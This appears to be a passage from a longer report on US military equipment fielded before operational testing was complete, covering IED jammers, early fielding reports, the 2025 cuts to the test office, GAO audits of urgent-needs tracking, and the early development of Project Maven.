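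Soldiers often turned the jammer off. They noticed at once when their radio went dead, but the jammer gave little sign of whether it was working, so the radio was bound to seem more important. Rear Admiral Arch Macy told Atkinson that other crews switched on jammers they didn't know how to use and wrongly thought they were protected. A senior officer in Baghdad said investigators had found that some fatal attacks used a trigger frequency that proper jamming could have blocked. Neither gave a number of deaths, and the officer did not say how many of the jammers in those attacks were off, wrongly set or blocked by another device.

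### The repairs

The quickest fix was to send people who understood radio warfare. The Army had few of them, but the Navy had long experience in the field. Its first 33 specialists reached Baghdad on 15 April 2006, and hundreds followed. They adjusted jammers and antennas and taught soldiers how to use them. In March 2007 General William Wallace, head of the Army's training command, said the specialists had solved the problem "for the present", according to Route Fifty's *Army can now jam IEDs without disrupting communications* (2007). He based this partly on a recent visit to the Middle East, where he had heard no complaints.

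That was probably too optimistic. In July, Nextgov's *The hidden killers* (2007) reported that the Pentagon was about to send some 20 laptops with experimental software to Baghdad to help convoy leaders avoid interference. The Army had also hoped to replace the Navy's specialists by March 2008, but *First electronic warfare warrant officers graduate* (Young, 2009) reports that the Army's first eight such officers did not graduate until July 2009.

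The laptops were part of an effort to plan frequencies jointly. In early 2006 an Army intelligence officer in Baghdad kept a huge spreadsheet of the frequencies insurgents used, and a Navy engineer matched them against the 14 types of jammer. Specialists in the United States analysed each update, and the military e-mailed new settings to units in Iraq. This took weeks, and insurgents moved to other frequencies in the meantime. Atkins said the military also had no single authoritative source for friendly frequencies, and some of its databases were not updated in real time. The new software was supposed to show friendly transmitters on a three-dimensional map and predict where they would interfere.

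GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009) found that no single organisation coordinated the Pentagon's work against homemade bombs before 2006. On 24 May 2006 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made the Navy the single manager for ground-based jammers, a role that has since passed to the Army, according to the Department of Defense's *CREW Technology*. The Lexington Institute, a think tank, notes that each service still went on to develop its own systems.

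The Navy later developed JCREW, a joint family of jammers with common hardware and software. In April 2015 it approved JCREW for operational testing, with low-rate production to follow, according to Naval Sea Systems Command's *JCREW Counter IED Program Approved for Operational Testing* (2015). This was the normal order of testing before production, about 12 years after the first jammers had gone to war.

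### What the jammers achieved

The best evidence that jammers worked is that insurgents mostly stopped using radio triggers. In early 2006, radio-controlled bombs made up 70 per cent of homemade bombs in some parts of Iraq. By that summer they made up less than half across the country, and by autumn 2007 only 10 per cent. Insurgents had little reason to give up a convenient trigger unless it had stopped working.

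But they didn't stop planting bombs. American forces recorded about 50 a day in January 2006 and about 100 a day in 2007, according to Atkinson's *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (2007). Suppose half of those in January 2006 were radio-controlled, which is only a guess. The monthly totals would then have changed roughly as follows:

| | January 2006 | Autumn 2007 |
|---|---|---|
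| Radio-controlled bombs | 750 | 300 |
| All other bombs | 750 | 2,700 |

The war was getting worse anyway, so jammers did not cause all of the increase in bombs without radio triggers, but many insurgents did change triggers. By autumn 2007, 40 per cent of bombs used a simple wire. The Pentagon had wanted this change because troops had a better chance of finding the wire and catching the person holding the other end. Over a quarter went off when the victim drove over them, stepped on them or passed a sensor, so no insurgent had to be nearby.

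The official estimates of the benefit are weaker evidence. General Richard Cody said in March 2005 that jammers had contributed to a 40 per cent drop in bomb casualties, but he didn't say how large their share was. An officer named Moon told the U.S. Army that the number of radio-controlled bombs fell from 1,700 to 2,200 a month to 750 after the Navy's specialists arrived. His starting figure looks high for early 2006, since 50 bombs a day, counting every kind, is only about 1,500 a month. Colonel Laurie Buckhout, an Army electronic warfare chief, said jammers had saved thousands of lives, according to DVIDS's *Technology, Threats Accelerate Army Focus on Ground Electronic Warfare*. This may be true, but it is as hard to check as the claims about lives saved by MRAPs.

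The cost is uncertain too. Shachtman (2011) says in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* that the Pentagon bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion, or about $340,000 each. Jammers in a large 2007 contract cost about $72,000 each, so the $17 billion probably includes substantial spending on development, upgrades and support.

### A fault between the devices

Some equipment sent to Iraq to counter roadside bombs had faults of its own. The Pentagon withdrew Forerunner, a remote-controlled vehicle, because its controls were sluggish and it gave some operators motion sickness. Most jammer interference, however, was an integration failure, in which systems that work alone fail to work together. A jammer could block every trigger on its list, and it and a radio could pass separate tests, yet a crew might be unable to use both on the same truck. Poor training and Duke's trouble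 with city noise added to the problem, but they were different faults.

Integration failures are easy to miss because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of devices. Fourteen types of jammer make 91 pairs that might interfere with each other (14 × 13 / 2). Pairing each type with the seven kinds of radio, satellite and tracking equipment on the Navy's list adds 98. The total is 189 pairs, not counting different jammer settings or the Iraqi army's equipment, and a fifteenth type would add 21 more. The manager of one jammer programme had no control over most of these devices and could not have fixed the problem alone.

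No test range could have reproduced all of this in 2003, and waiting for one would have left troops exposed to bombs that jammers could stop. But testers could have found the most basic fault without a model of Baghdad, by parking a truck with its usual radios, switching on the jammer and trying to talk. They could have done this in a few days while the factory built the first batch. Crews would then have known before their first patrol which radios the jammer would block.

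## Reports on systems used before their operational tests were finished

In October 2006, when the services had already sent thousands of jammers to Iraq, Congress gave the operational test office a new reporting duty. The Director must report to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress if the Pentagon decides to put a major programme into operational use, or to release procurement money for it, before the full-rate production decision. The office calls this an early fielding report. The U.S. Code sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable" after the Pentagon decides.

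The report comes after the Pentagon has decided to use the weapon, so it can't prevent that use, and a ship may be at sea before the office finishes writing it. But a captain can still learn from the report which functions not to rely on, and Congress can use it to question the next purchase.

As after a complete operational test, the Director must say whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable. With the testing unfinished, the answer to both is often no. The 2006 amendment also calls for any other information about the system's capabilities that the Director considers appropriate, which is usually more useful to a commander. In his last annual report, Gilmore wrote that his office had drawn on all available data. According to DOT&E, when it identified problems, the services either fixed them before deployment or told the commanders who depended on the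 equipment.

The duty also covers some small programmes, because this part of the law treats any programme the Director designates for oversight as "major", whatever its cost. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list therefore affects how many early deployments lead to a report.

In fiscal 2011 DOT&E issued four early fielding reports, on a Navy satellite terminal, an unmanned helicopter, a version of the Mark 82 bomb and new software for a submarine torpedo. In fiscal 2014 it sent five to Congress, including reports on a backpack radio and a very large bomb for buried targets. It also wrote a sixth, on a radar system for detecting cruise missiles, that did not go to Congress. Gilmore put the total at more than 20 between 2009 and 2016, or about three a year, when the office oversaw roughly 310 programmes.

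These counts understate how often troops used equipment early, because the office sometimes used another kind of report. In 2011, for example, it sent Congress special reports on two types of MRAP. Even by these counts, early fielding was not rare. In fiscal 2014, the office sent Congress six reports on completed initial operational tests and almost as many early fielding reports.

### Torpedo defence for aircraft carriers

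The South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in March 2010, and investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo. By then, the US Navy had been working for more than ten years on a way to destroy incoming torpedoes. After the sinking and an urgent request from its Fifth Fleet, which operates in the Middle East, the Navy sped up the work. It also decided to protect aircraft carriers and supply ships instead of destroyers, according to *SSTD*, DOT&E's fiscal 2013 summary of the programme.

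The carrier tows a long cable fitted with underwater microphones. Software picks out the sound of a torpedo and alerts the crew, who launch a small interceptor torpedo to explode near the incoming one. The Navy also planned to equip the cable with active sonar, which would send out pulses and detect torpedoes from the echoes.

In March 2013 the Navy installed a prototype of the warning system on the carrier *George H. W. Bush*, and it tested the system at sea five times that year, for about 142 hours in all. The crew had ten chances to detect a practice torpedo in May and six in November. Only the November test used the arrangement that the Navy would deploy, with civilian sound specialists watching the displays. DOT&E did not publish the number of detections. Even if the specialists made all six detections in November, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 39 per cent, by the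 calculation used earlier for helmets.

The tests were also easier than a real attack. The Navy held most of them in waters with better sound conditions and fewer noises that could set off a false alarm than the places where it expected to fight. To avoid hitting the carrier, both the practice torpedoes and the interceptors ran deeper than they would in combat. Interception is harder near the surface, where most real torpedoes would be.

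The Navy still deployed the interceptors on the *Bush*, which sailed for the Fifth Fleet's waters in February 2014. The early fielding report followed in April, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2014 summary, *SSTD TWS & CAT*. Between those dates, the Navy discovered a fault in the device that arms the interceptor's warhead, which would have made the weapon much less effective. Engineers designed a fix, but safety concerns and the ship's schedule prevented them from installing it on the interceptors already at sea. The ship apparently carried the faulty weapons until it came home in November.

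That month the Navy tried a temporary version of the system on a second carrier, the *Theodore Roosevelt*. The Navy completed only two of the four planned trials, partly because of bad weather. The new active sonar failed, and the *Roosevelt* deployed without it in March 2015. The test office sent a second early fielding report the same month. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2015 summary, *SSTD TWS and CAT*, the completed testing had not shown an effective capability against realistic torpedo attacks. The Navy still had to carry out 14 of the report's recommendations. It later deployed the system on three more carriers, the *Harry S. Truman*, the *Dwight D. Eisenhower* and the *Nimitz*.

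Most of the system's ability to detect torpedoes came from the contractors' specialists who sailed with the carriers, not its software. The fiscal 2016 edition of DOT&E's *SSTD TWS and CAT* also reported that the crews of the *Roosevelt* and the *Truman* rarely put the cable in the water. The cable couldn't detect torpedoes from the deck, so it made the carriers no safer for most of those voyages. The Navy had hoped to learn from the deployments, but it collected little data on false alarms or reliability.

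Sending the prototype to sea also delayed the finished product. DOT&E estimated the delay at three to four years, and the Navy moved the planned date for a first full capability from 2018 to 2022. The same small group of engineers had to build the equipment, install it, maintain it on the carriers and develop the next version. Each new cable went straight to a departing ship, so the developers had no complete system to test. The formula given earlier for the cost of delay does not account for early fielding delaying the better version.

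The system improved. In an October 2017 test it detected and engaged a torpedo in favourable conditions, and its active sonar had become much more reliable. But the Navy had already decided in 2016 to stop funding development after fiscal 2017, according to DOT&E's *SSTD TWS CAT*. In September 2018 it suspended all work on the system and planned to remove the equipment from its carriers by fiscal 2023. The interceptor's ability to destroy a torpedo was still untested, according to DOT&E's *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System*.

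The Navy's top acquisition official confirmed that the service was cancelling its anti-torpedo system, which Defense Daily valued at more than $700 million, because it performed poorly. The War Zone's *Sailors On U.S. Navy Carriers Are Still Training To Use Unreliable Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes* (2019) explained that sailors on the *Eisenhower* were still training on the system in the summer of 2019 because they had to stay qualified until the Navy removed it from the ship.

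No enemy fired a torpedo at any of these carriers, so the weaknesses killed no one. There was a reasonable case for the first deployment, because the Navy's existing defences relied on decoys and a crew that knew the interceptor's limits might have been better off with it than without it. The case was much weaker for the fourth and fifth carriers. By then the office had issued two reports, the crews were hardly using the equipment, and each installation took people and parts away from making it effective.

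### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Littoral Combat Ship is a small, fast warship for coastal waters. It comes in two designs, *Freedom* and *Independence*, each named after its first ship. The Navy can equip either design with different sets of gear, called mission packages, for tasks such as fighting small boats or clearing mines.

The Navy sent the *Freedom* to U.S. Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, nearly two years earlier than planned. The voyage postponed developmental tests and the first part of the operational test until the ship returned. DOT&E published its early fielding report in July 2010.

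In March 2013 the *Freedom* left for an eight-month stay in Singapore. A quick assessment the Navy completed the previous December had found weaknesses in the ship's performance, reliability and crew training. The next early fielding report did not appear until December 2013, about nine months after the ship sailed. The Navy had still not done comprehensive operational testing of the class, according to DOT&E, but its fiscal 2014 budget request included about $1.8 billion for four more ships.

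The testers worried most about what would happen if an enemy hit a Littoral Combat Ship. In October 2014, at the request of the Secretary of Defense, DOT&E assessed the Navy's ideas for a new small warship. It concluded that the Navy could match a modern frigate's combat capabilities and protection only with a new design or major changes to the Littoral Combat Ship.

The Navy later ran shock trials, in which it sets off explosives in the water near a ship to see what breaks. *LCS Shock Trials Were Less Severe Than Navy Standard* (The Maritime Executive, 2016) reports that the Navy reduced the force of the explosions because it was worried about damage, and ended the *Freedom* class's trial after two of the three planned shots. The Navy argued that it did not know enough about how some of the ship's systems would respond to shock. That uncertainty was a reason to start with weaker explosions,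 but the trial was supposed to resolve it.

Gilmore (2016) told a Senate committee, in *The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Program*, that by December 2016 the Navy had eight littoral combat ships in commission and had deployed three in three years. Five of the eight had suffered major engineering breakdowns within a year. Gilmore told the House that month that he did not expect either design to survive high-intensity combat, because the Navy's requirements "accept the risk of abandoning the ship". The naval blogger ComNavOps (2016) quotes the passage in *LCS Assessment Update*.

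More testing before the first voyages would not have made the ships tougher, because the Navy had accepted their vulnerability when it wrote the requirement. But testers had also reported reliability problems by the end of 2012, and the Navy could have corrected those more cheaply while it had only a few ships. Waiting would also have done less harm than with the MRAPs, because the *Freedom* was going on peacetime patrols, not replacing a more dangerous ship in which sailors were being killed.

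Some of the missing tests were still not done years later. In June 2016, DOT&E sent a classified early fielding report on the mine-clearing package. Two of the package's devices, which helicopters use to find and destroy mines, had shown low reliability before the Navy released them to the fleet. At least seven years later, DOT&E wrote in a summary that it still had too little data to judge whether they had improved. The package's minesweeping system remained unsuitable for operational use.

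### New software for a submarine torpedo

The Mk 48 torpedo is the only weapon that American submarines use against ships and other submarines. In May 2019 the Navy issued new software for it before the initial operational test was complete, as Defense Daily reported. Testers had not yet tried one of the main changes in the upgraded torpedo, according to Inside Defense (2020). The test office responded with a classified early fielding report. It had written one in 2011 on an earlier version of the software.

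A software update is usually a poor candidate for early fielding, because the crew already has a version that works. Waiting would have delayed the improvement by a few months, whereas a serious fault in the new software could have left submarines unable to use their only type of torpedo. Fielding the update early makes sense if the old version could no longer hit the newest enemy submarines, but the Navy has not publicly given that reason.

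### The office after the 2025 cuts

Early fielding reports depend on action officers, the staff who follow a programme closely enough to assess it at short notice. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ordered it to drop any work that was redundant or that the law did not require. The law requires early fielding reports, so the office still had to produce them after losing many of the staff who did that work.

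Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, so some of the positions cut were empty.

The office has since regained some posts. GAO broke down the authorised civilian positions by unit:

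| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89, not 126, perhaps because it omits two directorates that the office abolished. The cyber unit has nearly all its posts back, but the land warfare unit, which would presumably oversee a vehicle like the MRAP, has 5 of its original 19.

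Action officers told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, often in fields they did not know well. Military Times (2026) reports that they pointed to a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes the use of jammers. Hegseth's order also ended contractor support within seven days, and a halt to one contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. According to GAO, the office also lost secure rooms, making it harder to oversee classified programmes.

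The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals in dealings with the services. More junior officials took on the role alongside their existing jobs. Rank matters because a deputy may have to tell an admiral that a system is not ready.

The oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office removed programmes that had finished or ended, along with some that it decided no longer needed oversight. A shorter list affects smaller programmes most, because the duty to report on early fielding applies to them only if the Director designates them. The carriers' torpedo warning system belonged to one of the Pentagon's smaller categories, and the interceptor was not formally an acquisition programme. If the office had not chosen to oversee them, the Navy could have sent both to sea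 without an independent report to Congress.

The office's coverage is thinnest in the middle tier. It received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of that tier, but in February 2026 it still covered only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts. Action officers were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

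GAO warned of a risk of undocumented shortfalls but did not confirm a case. Much of its evidence came from action officers, who had an interest in showing that the cuts did harm. Their warning is still plausible, and the lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, because GAO finished its audit about a year after the cuts began and it is hard for auditors to find faults that no tester has recorded.

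The office's insistence on larger test explosions led to changes in MRAPs and in tactics. That is a good answer to supporters of the cuts, who could argue that the reports seldom changed what the services did. They could point out that the Navy sent four more carriers to sea with the torpedo system after the first report on it. But even when the Navy disregards a report, a carrier's captain can learn from it not to count on the interceptor.

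Congress asked the office to explain how the reorganisation had affected its testing within 60 days of the 2026 spending act becoming law, but Congress had not received an answer by May 2026. The public will also know less about equipment fielded early, because the Pentagon decided in August to stop publishing the office's findings. The early fielding reports on the carriers' torpedo defence were already classified, so the public learned about the system's faults mainly from the office's yearly summaries, five of which came out before the Navy suspended the work.

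## What auditors found about tracking equipment after delivery

The operational test office wrote only a few early fielding reports a year, while Central Command's database listed 283 joint urgent requests between August 2004 and February 2010, or about 50 a year. So for most of the equipment sent to Iraq and Afghanistan, the commands and services had to find out for themselves whether it worked. In 2010 GAO reviewed how well they did this, and it examined the urgent request process again in 2011 and 2012.

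### Missing records

The auditors found that the joint, Army and Marine Corps databases weren't reliable enough to show how long equipment took to arrive, and that none of them recorded how well it performed. In the joint database, the date beside each step was the day someone recorded it, which could be long after it happened. The Army could track a request until officials approved a plan to pay for it, but had little information about it after that. If nobody reported a delivery, Army staff were supposed to close the request 120 days after the planned delivery date, so a closed request didn't show whether the troops had received their equipment.

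The Army's workload had also grown. Before the wars it received at most 20 requests a year, and by 2009, with no more headquarters staff, it was receiving about 290 a month. Army officials estimated that 97 per cent of these were only for a share of equipment the Army already had. The few requests for something new were the ones that most needed checking afterwards, but they were mixed in with thousands of routine ones.

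GAO therefore built its own timelines for 23 requests. It chose them for their variety and importance, so they illustrate what could happen but don't show how often it did. In 21 cases the first equipment reached troops within two years of the local commander's endorsement. The Pentagon's original goal was 120 days, which officials had informally stretched to two years because they found it too hard to meet. These five cases show how differently the requests turned out:

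| Equipment | Days from endorsement to first delivery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Angel Fire, a surveillance camera system on aircraft | 357 | Worked only by day, though troops had asked for day and night |
| Radar for finding buried bombs, mounted on a Husky mine-detection vehicle | 497 | Officials approved 30 before the first one reached Afghanistan |
| Thermal rifle sight | 621 | Early sights went back for a design change |
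| X-ray vans for checkpoints | 509 | Already on sale, but the Army took 293 days to find the money |
| Active Denial System, a beam that heats the skin to drive people away | Never delivered | Commanders withdrew both requests |

Angel Fire was meant to help ground troops spot snipers and mortar teams day and night. By December 2006, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), the Pentagon body that paid for much of the equipment against roadside bombs, had concluded that the infrared sensors weren't ready for use at night. The Pentagon still arranged about $34.5 million for the system two months later, and four aircraft with daytime cameras went to Iraq, where they stayed for more than 18 months. Joint officials told GAO that the service responsible had not tracked whether the aircraft performed as intended or reported back after the first delivery. The command that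 had requested the system withdrew its request in December 2008.

Before the aircraft left, JIEDDO already knew that Angel Fire couldn't see at night, so no further test was needed to show that. Nobody measured whether a daytime camera was worth keeping. It may well have been, since snipers also work by day. But joint leaders had no regular way to learn that the camera was useful or that the troops still lacked what they had asked for.

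Feedback from the field would have come too late to affect the first large order of the Husky radar. Testing began in March 2008, JIEDDO approved the purchase of 30 systems that September, and the first arrived in Afghanistan in February 2009. According to GAO, the Pentagon's Inspector General found that JIEDDO decided to produce the radar in large numbers before determining whether it was effective and suitable.

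The thermal sight is a better example. The Marine Corps ordered 2,192 and began sending them out in July 2008. The early ones went back for a design change. Only 528 had reached Iraq by March 2009, so the manufacturer could include the change in much of the order. Marines still had mixed opinions of the sight.

The Active Denial System is the only one of the five cases in which officials insisted on evidence before use. Guards at a detention centre in Iraq wanted it to control riots, but the Pentagon refused to use it on detainees until someone had used and evaluated it in the field. That is a sensible rule for a new weapon used on people who can't leave. The Marines, who had made the other request, dropped it because they thought the machine was too complex to repair in a war zone.

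### Whose job it was to report

In 2007 the Joint Staff tried to require feedback on equipment bought for joint needs. The combatant commands objected that they were busy running wars and that the law made the services responsible for equipping troops. The services replied that the commands should report on the equipment because they had asked for it and were using it. The proposal failed, partly because of this dispute. The Joint Staff started again in 2008 and had not finished by April 2010.

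Each side had a point, because only the command could see the equipment in use, but it needed the service's engineers and testers to measure performance. The Army assessed equipment it had bought, including some for joint needs, but concentrated on Army questions. The Joint Staff couldn't learn from those assessments whether the equipment had met the wider need or whether the Pentagon should keep it for the long term.

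In March 2011 GAO counted at least 31 organisations with a significant role in meeting urgent needs, and eight separate processes for handling requests. In reply to a 46-question survey, most of the organisations that responded said they did not collect all the data needed to judge how well their equipment performed. One described its evidence as largely anecdotal. More than a third did not collect the information required for the tracking databases, or did not pass it on.

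One programme office did measure how much of its equipment was ready for use, but it never entered the figures in the joint or service databases because it thought that was someone else's job. Officials at the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, which ran the joint database, said they relied on what others had entered. Even if the office had shared its figures, they would have shown only whether the equipment was running, not how well it performed, such as what share of bombs a detector found.

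The Pentagon could not readily say how much its urgent needs efforts cost. GAO added up the organisations' own figures and reached $76.9 billion for fiscal 2005 to 2010, in 2010 dollars. MRAPs accounted for $40.4 billion of this and JIEDDO for $19.5 billion. The true total was probably higher, because some organisations gave no figures.

Several organisations were also working on the same problems, with eight having a role in surveillance equipment and five in countering roadside bombs. The Army and Marine Corps each developed a mine roller, a set of heavy wheels that a truck pushes ahead of it to set off buried bombs. The Marine version cost about $85,000, and the Army's between $77,000 and $225,000. Officials disagreed about which worked better, and the Pentagon had never tested them against each other. JIEDDO was paying for some or all of both projects but could not make the services choose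 one.

The Pentagon gained little from paying for two rollers without finding out which was better. Duplication isn't always wasteful, though, as the MRAP programme's competing suppliers showed.

Organisations sometimes worked together. The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, Central Command, JIEDDO and the Army combined eight related requests for surveillance and base protection into one system, which the Army fielded about six months after the money arrived.

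### Success counted as delivery

GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) measured how quickly the Pentagon responded to urgent needs. The auditors selected all 14 joint needs validated between April 2008 and December 2010 that would cost more than $100 million, and 14 smaller ones at random. They dropped three, leaving 25 needs that the Pentagon was trying to meet through 45 projects. Only 30 of those projects had usable dates for measuring the time from validation to first delivery, actual or planned.

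The main finding was that 26 of the 30 had met the two-year goal or expected to. Seven of those 26 were still forecasts:

| | Within two years | More than two years |
|---|---|---|
| Already delivered | 19 | 2 |
| Not yet delivered, by current estimate | 7 | 2 |

The median time was 13 months for the delivered projects and an estimated 19 for the rest. The estimate should be treated with some caution because more than half of the projects had been delayed. Both times are still short compared with those of a major programme.

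Much of the delay came before anyone had built anything. Products already on sale reached troops quickly once a contract was signed, but officials took longer to identify, fund and contract for them than for products that needed more development. Government laboratories and engineering centres also had to wait for other organisations to send them money. Programme offices, which had experience of the whole buying process, delivered sooner.

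The 23 cases from 2010 had much the same problem. Funding caused difficulty in 11 of them, the technology was immature or complex in 14, and seven had both problems. One set of communications equipment took 474 days to reach Afghanistan, and officials spent 131 of those days settling which service would pay. The Secretary of Defense used the rapid acquisition authority to move money only four times between 2005 and 2009, for a total of $170 million, well below the legal limit. Officials told GAO that the services seldom asked him to do so because taking the money could disrupt their existing programmes. Testing also took time in some of the technically difficult cases, but cutting it would not have resolved the disputes over funding.

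A weakness of the auditors' measure was that they stopped counting when the first units received the equipment, whether or not it worked. By that standard, Angel Fire succeeded with more than a year to spare. First delivery can also fall far short of the whole need. One request in the 2010 study asked for fire protection on almost 49,000 vehicles of 17 types. The recorded time of 521 days covers only Humvees, and Army officials said the full request might take many years.

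The measure also starts late. In 2012 GAO counted from validation, and in 2010 it counted from the local commander's endorsement. In the 13 earlier cases with records, getting from a written joint request to that endorsement took between 6 and 446 days. Many of the officers drafting and reviewing requests had little training in the process and learned it on the job.

A two-year delivery target is still useful, because equipment can't help anyone until it arrives. But if it is the only target, a programme manager has little reason to spend money on finding out what happened after delivery, since a good result adds nothing to the manager's record and a bad one reopens a finished project.

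### Why reports from the field fall short

A unit in combat has little time to fill in forms about its equipment, and it may not be the unit that requested the equipment. At least 13 of the 21 deliveries in the 2010 study came more than a year after the request was endorsed. By then, many of the soldiers who had described the problem would have gone home, leaving others to judge the solution. Reviewing officers also rotated often, so each new one had to learn the system.

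Central Command officials told GAO that they were unaware of some projects under way for their own troops, or of when to expect the equipment, so they could hardly have arranged an evaluation in advance.

The records were also hard to combine. The Army kept its requests on a classified system, and officials at one combatant command said they could not see any of the services' databases. As a result, a command could request equipment without knowing that a service was already developing it or had tried it with disappointing results. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of urgent requests reveals where forces are weak.

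Even complete records might not have shown which equipment worked best, because combat provides no proper comparison group. Suppose that units using one mine roller would average seven deaths a year from buried bombs, and similar units using a better roller would average five. If each death is independent, the units with the better roller would still have at least as many deaths as the others in about one year out of three, by chance. Real units also drive on different roads and face different enemies, which makes the comparison even harder. On a test range, engineers could push both rollers over the same buried triggers hundreds of times.

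Some tests therefore lose much of their value if the Pentagon leaves them until after delivery and relies on reports from the troops. Comparing two products, for example, is much easier on a range than in the field. Field use is better for discovering things that testers didn't anticipate, such as a new kind of bomb or a sight that Marines find awkward to use.

### What the Pentagon did about it

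GAO made nine recommendations in 2010, including a formal way for the services to give feedback on how well equipment had met joint needs, reliable records of each step, better training for Army officers, and a senior council to settle funding quickly. The Pentagon agreed with four, including the one on feedback, and partly agreed with five. For example, it preferred to use existing councils for funding. The auditors welcomed the Pentagon's promise of new policy but weren't sure it would include a way to hear from the troops.

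Their doubt was justified, at least at first, as the new policy was still a draft a year later and most of the organisations surveyed lacked full performance data. GAO then made five recommendations, including common rules across the department, a single office to lead the work, and a review of which organisations to merge. The Pentagon accepted all five but left most of the details to a report due to Congress in January 2012. The next month, the acting head of acquisition wrote to Congress that officials were still developing policy options. By then the department had set up a Senior Integration Group with authority to rank urgent projects and clear obstacles.

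In 2012, GAO recommended that the Pentagon buy existing products faster, fund laboratories earlier, write a decision memorandum for every project and keep the combatant commands informed. The Pentagon agreed to all of these recommendations, but none required anyone to measure performance after delivery.

The Pentagon's 2019 instruction requires an assessment after deployment that covers much of what the auditors asked for in 2010. But the instruction accepts users' comments in place of a field test, so a programme could comply with evidence as anecdotal as that described in the 2011 survey.

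In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated rounds, regularly ask users for feedback and use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular product. The Pentagon's policies for urgent purchases and software included some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, mostly left them out.

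The route with the most freedom to skip tests has some of the better test policy. This is probably because urgent and software programmes expect to deliver something incomplete and improve it, so their rules have to specify how users will give feedback. Rules for major programmes are written on the assumption that most of the learning will be over before delivery. The comparison covered only written policy, so it doesn't show that urgent programmes now collect better evidence from the field than they did in 2010.

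GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly that the Pentagon and the services write these practices into their test policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. A month before the report came out, Hegseth had ordered the department to reduce test oversight and make testing more adaptable. The auditors had already sent their draft to the Pentagon and did not assess the order. More adaptable testing could give users a larger role, but less oversight will leave fewer people outside the programme to ask for the results.

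## Project Maven: image recognition sent to a war within eight months

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up a small team to bring image-recognition software into the war against Islamic State. By December, American special operations troops had the first version. The team, known as Project Maven, tracked how people used the software and changed it within days, which few urgent programmes in Iraq and Afghanistan had managed. But it published very little about how well the software worked, and the military later used Maven for a much more dangerous job than its original one.

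### From a memo to a drone feed

American drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. A team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone produced, according to Allen (2017), and nobody looked at most of the footage. Much of the analysts' work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who directed Maven, thought it unrealistic to hire 1,000 more analysts.

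The idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who later ran the project day to day. To win Work's support, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. That was enough to impress Work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven.

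In his memo, Work told the team to label data, find or develop algorithms, and connect them to existing military systems in 90-day rounds (Department of Defense, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, 2017). The team began with six people, none of them AI experts. Congress funded it about two months later, and Allen puts the cost at about $70 million.

In July, Cukor said the software would first look for 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said the Pentagon's "rapid acquisition authorities" gave the team about 36 months to learn how to buy AI, but didn't name the law he meant. Work's memo cites no request from a combat commander, and 36 months is longer than the two years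 the urgent needs channel allows. The public record therefore doesn't show whether that channel's rules, including its required assessment, applied to Maven.

People have to draw boxes around thousands of trucks and label them before a model can learn to recognise one. The Maven team had more than 150,000 labelled images by December and hoped for a million by the end of January. It hired a labelling company and four startups, and each startup trained its own model on the same data. Shanahan called this "the Darwinism approach" in OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018), recorded in November 2017. The team also had to build its own computing clusters, because the Pentagon had not designed its cloud systems for training neural networks.

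The models ran on the computers that received the drones' video. They drew a box around each object they detected and followed it across the screen. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then calculated the object's coordinates and displayed it on a map, a job that analysts had done by hand.

The first users were special operations analysts watching video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) places them at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, but Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the site was Baladogle, in Somalia. Somalia is more likely, because Shanahan had said in November that the first units to get the software were in Africa, and Government Executive also reports that the team trained the models on Middle Eastern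 video and then found the landscape different.

### How to score a detector

Engineers test a detector on video that people have already labelled. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right name and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. They then calculate two figures:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes the detector drew

recall = objects the detector found / all objects present

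Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed objects. Engineers can usually raise one if they accept a decrease in the other. If they set the detector to draw a box only when its confidence score is high, it will produce fewer false alarms but miss more trucks.

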